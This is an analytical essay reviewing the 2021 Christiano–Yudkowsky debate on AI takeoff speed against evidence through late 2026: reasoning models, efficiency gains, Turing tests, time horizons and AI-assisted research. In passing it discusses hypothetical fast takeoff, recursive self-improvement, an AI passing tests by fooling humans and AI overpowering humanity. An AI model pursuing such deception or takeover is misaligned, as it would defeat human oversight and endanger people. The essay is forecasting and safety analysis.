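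In 2026 a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). The share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. Yudkowsky had said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. In 2001, 54 percent of American workers used a computer at work. AI had reached about the same share nine years before 2035, though many of those workers used it only occasionally.

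Institutions adopted AI quickly where the work was digital and few rules applied, roughly as Shulman and Cotra had predicted, so it is hard to say that they refused AI in general. But current AI is also most capable in those industries, so the Census figures cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effect of usefulness. Separating them would require comparing industries where AI does the work equally well but the rules differ. Three quarters of businesses still did not use AI at all, and neither side had predicted how many businesses would not be using it.

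Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would make him think "oh damn I am in the Eliezerverse", meaning the world as Yudkowsky described it. Christiano said one sign would be a big mismatch between what AI looked technically able to do and what it actually did, so that "AI looks really smart but it's just not adding much value". Another would be low overall growth of AI, since he forecast that this growth would rise to absurd levels quite fast. The next day he added a third sign, AI that could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it stayed small.

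Low growth and small investment clearly did not happen, but the mismatch between AI's abilities and its economic effects did partly appear. By the autumn of 2026 AI was solving well-known open problems in mathematics, but only 37 percent of companies in McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not risen. A few laboratories and software firms gained a great deal from AI, while most other companies could not identify a gain in their accounts. This is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than Christiano would have liked, though customers were paying $100 billion a year for AI and presumably found it useful.

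Profits and revenue may also understate AI's value, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2021. Epoch AI's "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. When prices drop that fast, customers can get much more work from AI without paying more. Their competitors can do the same, so the benefit may go to whoever buys the final product.

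## Whether general ability needed a new kind of system

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would have to change in a system like GPT-3 before it could think as well as a person. Both thought that GPT-3 did not really understand what was going on and that later models would. On 21 September 2021 Christiano said he did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a core of generality, and that he expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level. He thought larger networks of the same kind would be enough, with routine fixes and perhaps a different training objective, because predicting the next word gave a noisy signal. Yudkowsky expected that reaching human level would first take a big architectural innovation, like the one he believed had occurred in the brains of human ancestors.

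Whether general ability needed a new kind of system affected how long the human-level period would last. If Christiano was right, each model would be somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers would spend years with systems about as capable as a rather dull person before they had brilliant ones. If an essential ingredient was missing, models without it would be of little use for research, however large they became. Whoever found the ingredient could use the chips, data and engineers the industry had already assembled for the older kind of system to make the new kind just as large within months.

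### Christiano's five suggestions

Earlier that afternoon Yudkowsky had said it would favor his view if GPT-type systems stopped improving and needed an architectural innovation to go much further. Christiano thought this test was too easy to meet, since GPT-3 already differed from GPT-2 in its normalization, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Yudkowsky did not count normalization as an architectural innovation, though he did count the transformer. He asked Christiano to name five possible innovations and said he would classify each as small or large.

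| Christiano's suggestion | Yudkowsky's rating |
|---|---|
| Replace attention, by which a transformer consults earlier text, with a search through a much longer stretch of text | Borderline: minor if the text is 3 times longer, big if it is 100 times longer |
| Add layers that solve an optimization problem inside the network | Big |
| Carry internal activity over from one stretch of text to the next, and use the same weights in every layer | Not large compared with Transformer-XL, which already did the first part |
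| Give the network random internal actions and train them with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method | "it sounds large", if he had understood it |
| Mixture of experts, in which each word passes through only a few parts of a large network | Tempted to call it small |

Christiano said that by these definitions the field was already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky answered that big changes are easy to try, but that few work, and those that do usually bring a minor improvement. He considered Transformer-XL a large change with a small effect. They could therefore infer little from the size of a change about whether it would supply what GPT-3 lacked.

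### Why they could not bet on it

Cotra asked what GPT-4 or GPT-5 should be unable to do if Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky did not name a task, but he expected GPT-6 or something like it to have at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3, one he could rate in advance as larger than a new normalization method. He also thought GPT-5 would need a change that let it do a different kind of thing before it could "start-to-awaken", and that this change would be greater than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Christiano expected that GPT-5 "would foom if you ask it but take a long time".

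Yudkowsky thought this was hard to bet on. He expected developers to put every useful innovation into GPT-5, including those that made no deep difference, so finding a new component there would prove little. The decisive change might also be an odd trick that worked much better than anyone expected. He admitted that he would not have recognized the transformer as important from a description. He also did not want to name the innovations he thought would matter most, in case someone built them.

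Christiano's position was also hard to state precisely, since he expected plenty of changes too. He thought that with continued improvement, LSTMs, an older type of network, would need only about three times as much computing power as transformers to model language equally well. Yudkowsky was skeptical. Christiano noted that such comparisons are rarely made because nobody spends much effort perfecting an old design once a better one exists.

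Christiano then proposed a better question, which was whether the models that mattered would be radically better than the existing trend for transformers. The alternative was that they would lie on that trend, with new ideas only keeping them there or saving a factor of 10 to 100 in computing power. He said this felt like the most fundamental difference, but Yudkowsky was running out of energy, and they stopped without attaching numbers to it.

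### What developers changed

Two of the five suggestions came true in some form. Mixture of experts became common. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Contexts also became much longer. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, while Google announced a version of Gemini in February 2024 that could take in a million. That is nearly 500 times as many, well past the point at which Yudkowsky had said the change would be "more of a game-changer". Developers mostly achieved this by making attention more efficient and training on longer texts, not by replacing attention with a search.

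Both changes fit Christiano's account fairly well. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that mixture of experts and similar innovations mattered mainly because they made more computing power usable. As networks grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and much architectural research consists of removing these obstacles. Christiano had expected such changes to keep models on the old trend.

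The larger change was reinforcement learning. OpenAI previewed the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers start with an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. With enough training, models check their own steps, find mistakes and try other approaches without being shown how. On a 2024 American school mathematics competition, OpenAI reported average scores of 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o and 74 percent for o1. DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero, which was given no human examples of reasoning to copy, improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the same competition during training.

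Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. Yudkowsky's phrase for the alternative, "stack more layers", therefore describes those years poorly.

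GPT-5, released in August 2025, was not quite the model discussed in 2021, when people took a new number to mean something like the hundredfold increase in spending between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 could have improved itself to superintelligence if left to work slowly, and it seems doubtful. That would require it to stay on course for years, and METR estimated its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at a little over two hours. Yudkowsky's forecast for GPT-6 set a low bar and almost certainly came true, because reasoning training is a bigger change than a new normalization method, if it counts as architectural at all. Yudkowsky also said that such a model might pass an informal test of intelligence "by fooling the humans more than by being smart". That looks wrong, because OpenAI's models were solving famous open problems by the autumn of 2026.

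### Reasoning as a routine change

There is a good case that reasoning models are what Christiano predicted. R1-Zero has the same layers and number of parameters as the DeepSeek model it started from. Only the training objective changed, and a new objective was the one thing besides scale that Christiano had said might be needed. The training method, reinforcement learning, was also old, and DeepMind had used it for AlphaGo.

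Reinforcement learning worked on language models partly because pretraining had already given them so much knowledge. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. On this account, reinforcement learning drew out abilities that pretraining had already made possible, so the source of generality was pretraining, the process that produced GPT-3.

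Epoch AI's measurements offer some support. They show that on three of four measures, the arrival of reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on. If the new training had given models a general ability to master unfamiliar domains, it would probably have helped there too. The models seem instead to have improved strongly at whatever developers trained them to do.

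### Reasoning as the missing ingredient

Yudkowsky could answer that he had rated this change as large. Christiano's fourth suggestion, random internal actions trained with REINFORCE, is the closest of the five to a reasoning model. Such a model picks each token of its reasoning partly at random, users usually do not see all of this reasoning, and developers train the choices with algorithms related to REINFORCE. But Christiano seems to have meant actions inside the network, whereas a reasoning model writes text and then reads it back.

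Yudkowsky cared most about whether a model could do a different kind of thing, so the unchanged architecture is not a decisive objection either. His example was the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, which changed the training as much as the network. Reasoning models could get better answers to a hard question by working on it for longer, which GPT-3 could not do well.

The gain was also very large for models with similar pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. OpenAI made that 22-point gain in eleven months. On Epoch AI's index, where o3 scored 147, OpenAI's best model gained fewer than 12 points over the next eleven months.

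In 2021 Cotra suggested that sharp upward breaks in performance should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, especially breaks in the relation between a model's size and its performance. Christiano agreed that any big break of that kind would be significant evidence. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is the closest public example, though OpenAI has not published the models' sizes. The comparison also leaves out the extra computing power o3 used in reinforcement learning and in answering each question.

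I think this makes reasoning more than a routine adjustment, but it did not arrive the way Yudkowsky feared. The first version was useful but limited, and competitors copied it. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company seems to have had a single acceleration, and nostalgebraist suggested that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, this kind of training roughly doubled the pace of progress, and Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to exploit it fully.

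The unit distance conjecture was disproved in May 2026, twenty months after the preview of o1, so even if reasoning was the core of generality, researchers had well over a year with weak versions of it. Yudkowsky could still argue that the real core has yet to appear and that disproving a famous conjecture did not require it. But he would then be conceding that systems without the core can do a great deal of difficult intellectual work, which he had mostly doubted.

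### How quickly computing needs fell

Christiano also made a numerical forecast that does not depend on how innovations are classified. He predicted that the computing power needed for a given task would tend to take more than a year to halve, as OpenAI had found for matching AlexNet at image recognition.

In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over four years, that rate makes a given amount of computing power go about 1,300 times as far, compared with 16 times for a twofold annual gain. The 1,300-fold gain is well above the factor of 10 to 100 in Christiano's question about trends, although it came from many improvements rather than one.

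Part of the difference comes from the choice of task. AlexNet's level of performance was easy to reach by the end of the period OpenAI studied, and efficiency tends to improve faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Cotra's long forecast had relied mainly on the same study and assumed even slower progress.

Small experiments give a figure much closer to Christiano's. Patel and Han trained models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Better models alone contributed only about 1.24-fold a year, which gives little support to a theory in which architecture matters most.

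Frontier models use up to millions of times more computing power than that, and some innovations help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts cuts the computing power needed by about 10 percent in a small training run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. However, better data may matter less for large models, because they have enough capacity to learn from poor data as well. Patel and Han's experiments also left out reinforcement learning. Christiano's forecast therefore holds for the pretraining of small models but fails badly for AI's general abilities at the frontier, which matter more for takeoff.

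On the same afternoon, Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the hardware was worth "maybe" three months of progress in methods, while Christiano guessed about a year. At a sixfold improvement a year, better methods are worth a doubling of hardware about every four and a half months, which is closer to Yudkowsky's guess. Yudkowsky also expected software to matter more and more as AGI approached, and thought that this would be visible beforehand.

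The faster rate shortens the human-level period even if nothing was missing from GPT-3. Christiano had imagined that the time an AI would need to foom by itself would halve each year, in which case the first foom to finish would take about 17 months. If that time fell sixfold each year, the first to finish would take a little under seven months. An AI that could foom in two hours would still come about five years after one that needed two years, so a slower foom would happen first. Christiano's argument against a foom lasting hours still holds despite his mistake about the rate, but researchers would have less than half as long to respond once a foom had started.

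### The break in OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that at first seem to show the kind of break Cotra had described. The data give the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not seen in training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

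In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before.

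The horizontal axis of METR's graph, however, is the release date, so any break in it is a break over time. Cotra had specifically preferred breaks in the relation between size and performance. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power always lowers the loss by the same amount. If a company kept its training runs at one size for three years and then made them ten times larger, a graph of its loss over time would be flat and then steep, even though the relation between size and loss had not changed.

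Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026, which let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it already had. This would be a case of one company catching up. But standard scaling laws imply that loss should fall more and more slowly if computing power grows steadily, so the steep part of the graph does need an explanation like this, and better methods could be another part of it.

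There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI had little held-out data and that it changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer change might distort the earlier slope but could hardly cause a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole graph was an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubted this.

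These data also cannot measure the effect of reasoning training. As Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The big improvement between GPT-4o and o3 barely shows on the graph. Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

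He had raised a related difficulty in November 2021, when he said that knowing the percentage fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would give people almost no idea how far ahead GPT-3 was. He wanted to know how much more data or computing power the older method would have needed to match GPT-3. Answering that question for OpenAI's 2026 models would require knowing the size of each training run and how much computing power it used.

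## Human-level performance without a sudden takeoff

Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for signs that would show whose view was right. Christiano wrote that "the biggest giveaway of all" would be AI that the participants judged human-level on average, with no foom, or sudden takeoff, yet. Yudkowsky answered that neither of them expected this before the end of the world. Christiano thought they both expected it before a foom, but that "on average" might be far too rough to define. Yudkowsky then realized he had been thinking of a full Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

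Christiano did not say which view this sign would favor. Years of human-level AI without a sudden takeoff would fit his view better than Yudkowsky's. But he also restated the condition as "no crazy economic impact", and human-level AI that barely changed the economy would count against his view.

He had suggested two tests. In the strict one, a fairly smart judge would try to tell the AI from a fairly smart human, repeating the test a few times to learn what worked. He wanted a judge two standard deviations above average at the task, or roughly the best person in forty. In the weaker test, somebody would talk to the AI for an hour to judge whether it was as smart as a person, without trying to work out if it was an AI. Cotra had asked him for these details because she thought casual chatbots could already fool some people for a few minutes.

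Yudkowsky concluded that the strict test could not distinguish their views. He did not expect an AI to pass it before the end of the world, and Christiano did not expect one to pass it before world output had doubled in four years. But Yudkowsky thought GPT-6 or something like it might pass the weaker test.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 a machine beat people at Turing's original three-way game. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, in 73 percent of its games. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1,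 given the same instructions, in 56 percent. The judges were not just guessing, since they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 percent.

GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games without the invented personality, although it was the same model. The judges seem to have judged style more than intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a well-known trick for confusing language models, but few did this. They also did well when they chose as the human the witness who did not know something that any AI should know, so a modern model has to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

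This is close to the few minutes of casual chat that Cotra had in mind, and far from Christiano's strict test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that the judges were strangers who had only minutes of text conversation, and that experienced judges detect AI better. In Jones and Bergen's data, however, the number of games a judge had played made a significant difference among the Prolific workers but not among the students.

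*Beyond pass or fail*, a larger study from October 2026, does not settle the strict test either. It compared people's written answers with GPT-4's, and then with GPT-5's. About 1,900 people took part in each comparison, and the two models also acted as judges. But each person made only one judgment, and the researchers excluded anyone who had taken part in one of their earlier studies, so nobody could learn from experience as Christiano's judges would have.

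The hour-long test matters less now. A layperson who spent an hour with a model that was solving open mathematical problems in late 2026 would have little doubt that it was as smart as a human. An expert trying to unmask the same model might still succeed, perhaps because it knew too much. Since an AI can fail the strict test by being better than people, the test is a flawed measure of human-level ability.

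### Automated machine-learning researchers

Yudkowsky also asked Christiano to name the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled in four years. He wanted something that could prove one of them wrong while there was still time to notice. Christiano worried that his examples would be so advanced that Yudkowsky would say "well duh". His first was factories that build factories in under two years, which seemed to Yudkowsky like something that would come after the end of the world. Nothing like it exists in 2026. Christiano's next example, "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input", was more useful. A typical machine learning (ML) experiment in 2020 would train several versions of a network and compare the results.

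In early 2025 AI could do only part of this. OpenAI's PaperBench, released that April, tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, including all the code. The best agent earned 21 percent of the available marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in the field scored 41 percent in 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's o1.

METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering tasks. When both had two hours for a task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents quickly found the easy improvements but gained much less than the experts from additional time.

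By November 2026 most of that weakness had gone, at least on tasks with a clear score. METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimization. The models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. It seems very likely that such models can carry out many experiments of the kind people published in 2020, if someone tells them which ones to run.

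Whether that meets Christiano's description depends on how much "without human input" covers. A researcher also chooses the question, decides which results to follow up and notices when the whole approach is mistaken. Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence about these other parts of the job. At Google DeepMind in October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This suggests that AI mostly served as a capable assistant and did a smaller share of the work, the routine part, alone.

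Christiano said the developments on his list could come at the start of a four-year doubling of world output, so a fully automated researcher would not immediately prove him wrong. If such researchers appeared in late 2026, output would have until late 2030 to double. His forecast would fail if growth instead stayed anywhere near its recent 3.3 percent a year.

### Time horizons and the crossover

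METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete half the time, are the closest thing to the smooth curve Christiano imagined. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 METR put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* had found the same rate at the start of 2026, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of computing spending. By November 2026, progress had not slowed. If the rate holds, the horizon will reach a 40-hour working week in about two months, a working month in nine or ten, and a working year in under two years.

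Christiano expected a curve without sudden jumps, and so far the horizon curve appears to have none. He had guessed that AI's impact would double about once a year, while the horizon doubles more than three times as often. But a model with twice the horizon may be much less than twice as useful, because people can often break a long task into short ones and give them to a weaker model.

A 50 percent success rate is also too low for much unsupervised work. Early in 2026 the best model succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that took an expert programmer an hour and ten minutes or less. If a project has ten steps, each succeeds 80 percent of the time, and nobody catches the mistakes, all ten succeed about 11 percent of the time. The horizon for 80 percent success has presumably grown since, but it is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon METR usually reports.

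The measurements have become less certain as the models have improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones. The tasks are also nearly all software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the common use of the graph as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers in general. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, but similarly warns that the speedup may be limited to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

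In Christiano's crossover model, progress accelerates because AI does a growing share of the research. Time horizons began to grow faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but the best model could not yet do an hour's work reliably, so AI could hardly have been doing much research by itself. Progress sped up because people had found a better way to train models, so the acceleration is not evidence that the feedback loop in Christiano's model had started.

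Google DeepMind looked directly for signs that AI was speeding up AI development, and in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

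A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases," The News International, November 2026). This need not contradict the October report, because research may get harder as the easy ideas run out, and even a lot of help from AI might then only keep the index on its earlier trend. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and he gave no figure for how much slower progress would have been without AI.

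The crossover requires far more than this. If AI and people are perfect substitutes in research, research moves twice as fast once AI contributes as much as people do. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the actual speedup was behind the scenario, mainly because it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. It thought that even the twofold gain in coding speed that Anthropic's staff reported meant a much smaller gain for research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

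A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research. If coding takes up half of a research project and becomes twice as fast, the project takes three quarters of the time, which makes it only a third faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast. Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding also vary widely. One reader of the AI Futures Project's review noted that Anthropic's employees had reported speedups of anywhere from 30 to 700 percent for a single model.

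*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, argued that the sharp gain in capabilities he expected had not come, even though laboratories already used AI heavily in their research. Commenters disagreed about what to conclude from this. One found it unsurprising, because AI still depended on people to keep it from going in circles and could not evaluate its own work for long. In this commenter's view, the test of Yudkowsky's prediction begins when AI can work without people.

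AI might soon contribute as much to research as people do, even if no speed-up is visible yet. Suppose DeepMind would overlook a speed-up of less than 10 percent. AI might then already contribute a tenth as much as people do, and matching them would take a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. At Christiano's original rate of one doubling a year, that would take a little over three years. If AI's contribution doubles as often as the time horizon does, it would take about a year. The one-year estimate is probably too low, because the ability to do longer tasks does not translate directly into more research, but it shows how little warning a steady index would give.

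### How long the human-level period has lasted

Whether AI has reached human level depends on which ability one measures, so Christiano was right to doubt the phrase "on average". In September 2025 one participant in an online discussion thought language models were still well below a "village idiot" in many important ways and far above Einstein in others. Another thought that AI working alone was not yet as good as the worst professionals in many occupations, although it might already be better than the least capable human therapists and tutors.

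| What counts as human-level | When AI reached it | Length by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judges mistake it for a person in a five-minute chat | By March 2025 | About 21 months so far |
| It completes a skilled programmer's eight-hour task half the time | Roughly the first half of 2026 | 5 to 11 months so far |
| It does the work of a capable research mathematician | Between mid-2025 and May 2026 | A few months to a year and a half, and mostly over |
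| It contributes as much to AI research as people do | Not yet | Has not begun |

The date for eight-hour tasks comes from assuming steady growth between METR's figures for March 2025 and November 2026, so it could easily be wrong by a few months. The chat test gives the longest period but matters least to an alignment researcher, because a model can imitate a person convincingly without being able to help with research.

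For the original dispute, the most useful definition of the human-level period is the time when AI can do substantial work for researchers but does not yet drive its own progress. By this definition, the period had lasted about a year by December 2026 and was still going on. That rules out a jump from useful to overwhelming AI within hours or weeks, but the final stage could still be very fast. In early 2026, two researchers at the AI Futures Project forecast that going from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take about one year and about two years, respectively.

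### What Yudkowsky had meant by fast

Participants in the September 2025 discussion argued about whether evidence like this refuted Yudkowsky. The argument began with an old diagram of his that showed the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long scale of intelligence. Someone wrote on Twitter that the biggest lesson of recent years was that it had been completely wrong to show the gap as tiny. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism".

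In his defense, he added that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had offered on the subject, presumably the one on the Mathematical Olympiad. He also said that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

Those two models came out in May and September 2024. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI in November 2026 counts as Einstein's level in mathematics, AI crossed the gap in that field in 26 to 30 months. That is well within the five years Yudkowsky guessed in September 2021 for the roughly human phase, but many times longer than the crossing some people thought he had predicted.

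The participants at first disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Adam Scholl and others had read the diagram as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, and what AI had done by 2025 had no bearing on that. Yudkowsky settled the disagreement by explaining that he meant the time it takes to get from one apparent level to the other, and he had not changed his mind about the room above Einstein.

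The critics then turned to what Yudkowsky had written before 2021. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition from the earlier debate, in which "fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Scott Alexander had once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started to build a ring around the sun. A former MIRI employee also recalled understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. In this person's recollection, many of the predictions made around MIRI at the time only made sense on that assumption.

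Yudkowsky's defenders reasonably answered that his definition describes how long a foom takes once it starts, and nobody has seen one start. One participant pointed out that Christiano's test cannot yet count as evidence either, because world output has not doubled in four years or in one. The same participant argued that if takeoff had already begun in 2025, it was closer to what Christiano would call fast, since he had expected very powerful AI to transform the world visibly before incredibly powerful AI arrived. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the slow progress of the past few years as a victory for Christiano. But the idea that AI would go straight from the level of a cow to superintelligence still fails, because AI has now spent a long time in between.

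Another participant thought the slow crossing resulted from how people train language models. A network that learns to imitate human text rises from nothing to roughly human level within a single training run. After that, progress needs better data and new methods, which people have to supply, and collecting enough text by brilliant people is much harder than collecting text by ordinary people. In a foom, by contrast, the same process that brought the system to human level would carry it straight past. On this account, the old diagram might still be accurate for a different kind of AI.

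Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that measured time horizons had grown at least as quickly after companies stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs as before. The results of 2026 support him, since the horizon has grown tenfold a year and AI has surpassed mathematicians at solving well-known open problems. They don't settle the other question, because developers still had to change how they trained each new model.

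Another explanation was that knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. A language model has read far more than any person, including descriptions of how to solve problems, yet it needs much more data than a person to learn something new. AI might therefore cross the human range slowly, by accumulating knowledge, while a system that learned as efficiently as a person might cross it quickly. Someone objected that people improve more from a thousand games than game-playing AIs do partly because nobody has tried very hard to make the AIs learn from so few, since self-play can easily generate more. The networks are also far smaller than a brain.

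### Later verdicts on the debate

In 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano talk freely about the next three years and have somebody review the conversation afterwards. If one of them had given the other's prediction a thumbs-up, that prediction would not count as separating their views. Christiano liked the idea and said they might both think in retrospect that they had been right, which "will also be revealing".

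A participant in the September 2025 discussion briefly attempted such a review after rereading part of the transcripts, and judged that Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted more revenue, investment and other effects before AGI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. The participant also thought that Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet and that Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia, though the Nvidia question seemed a side issue. It was hard to compare the two overall because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

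This verdict came before the mathematical results of 2026, the growth in time horizons to more than a day, and Google DeepMind's report. The mathematical results and longer time horizons showed faster progress than Christiano had expected. The report fits his claim that AI would be useful to researchers for some time before it took over their work, though Yudkowsky had also imagined a slow early phase in which AI progress still depended on people.

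Opinions were still divided in 2026. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thought Christiano was ahead, but not by a huge margin, and mentioned the Olympiad bet as one of Christiano's missteps. A second commenter had agreed with Christiano's predictions when he made them, and objected to treating him as a lone exception among Yudkowsky's critics. In 2018 or 2019, this person had found only one scenario completely implausible: an AI improving itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable exists. People now say that Yudkowsky never predicted this and only refused to rule it out. The commenter was unsure whether that was true, but had read a good deal of MIRI's work and would have made bad predictions by relying on it.

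Someone else answered with Yudkowsky's 2008 paper, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in which he is openly undecided about the speed of takeoff and stresses that people should be able to cope with the fastest plausible case. In 2021 he likewise would not give a probability distribution. His emphasis on the fastest case also helps explain the misunderstanding, since a writer who spends most of his time on one case will seem to expect it.

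Christiano has apparently moved further than Yudkowsky. In 2022 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. According to the commenter who judged the gap not huge, Christiano said in a private conversation in 2026 that a slow takeoff by his own definition was only 40 percent likely. If both reports are accurate, his probability of a slow takeoff has fallen from about two in three to 40 percent.

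The 40 percent figure is second-hand and refers to Christiano's test of world output. AI progress could be steady and still fail that test if businesses adopt AI too late. Christiano may therefore have come to expect a fast takeoff by his own definition while still thinking that each powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor.

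## What AI has contributed to alignment research by late 2026

In 2021 Ngo and Shah hoped that AI of roughly human ability would help to align later systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that a weak AI could do the work, that people could trust a strong one to do it, or that anyone could check the results. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, turned the hope into a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he and his colleagues published the first strong example of one in April 2026.

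### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

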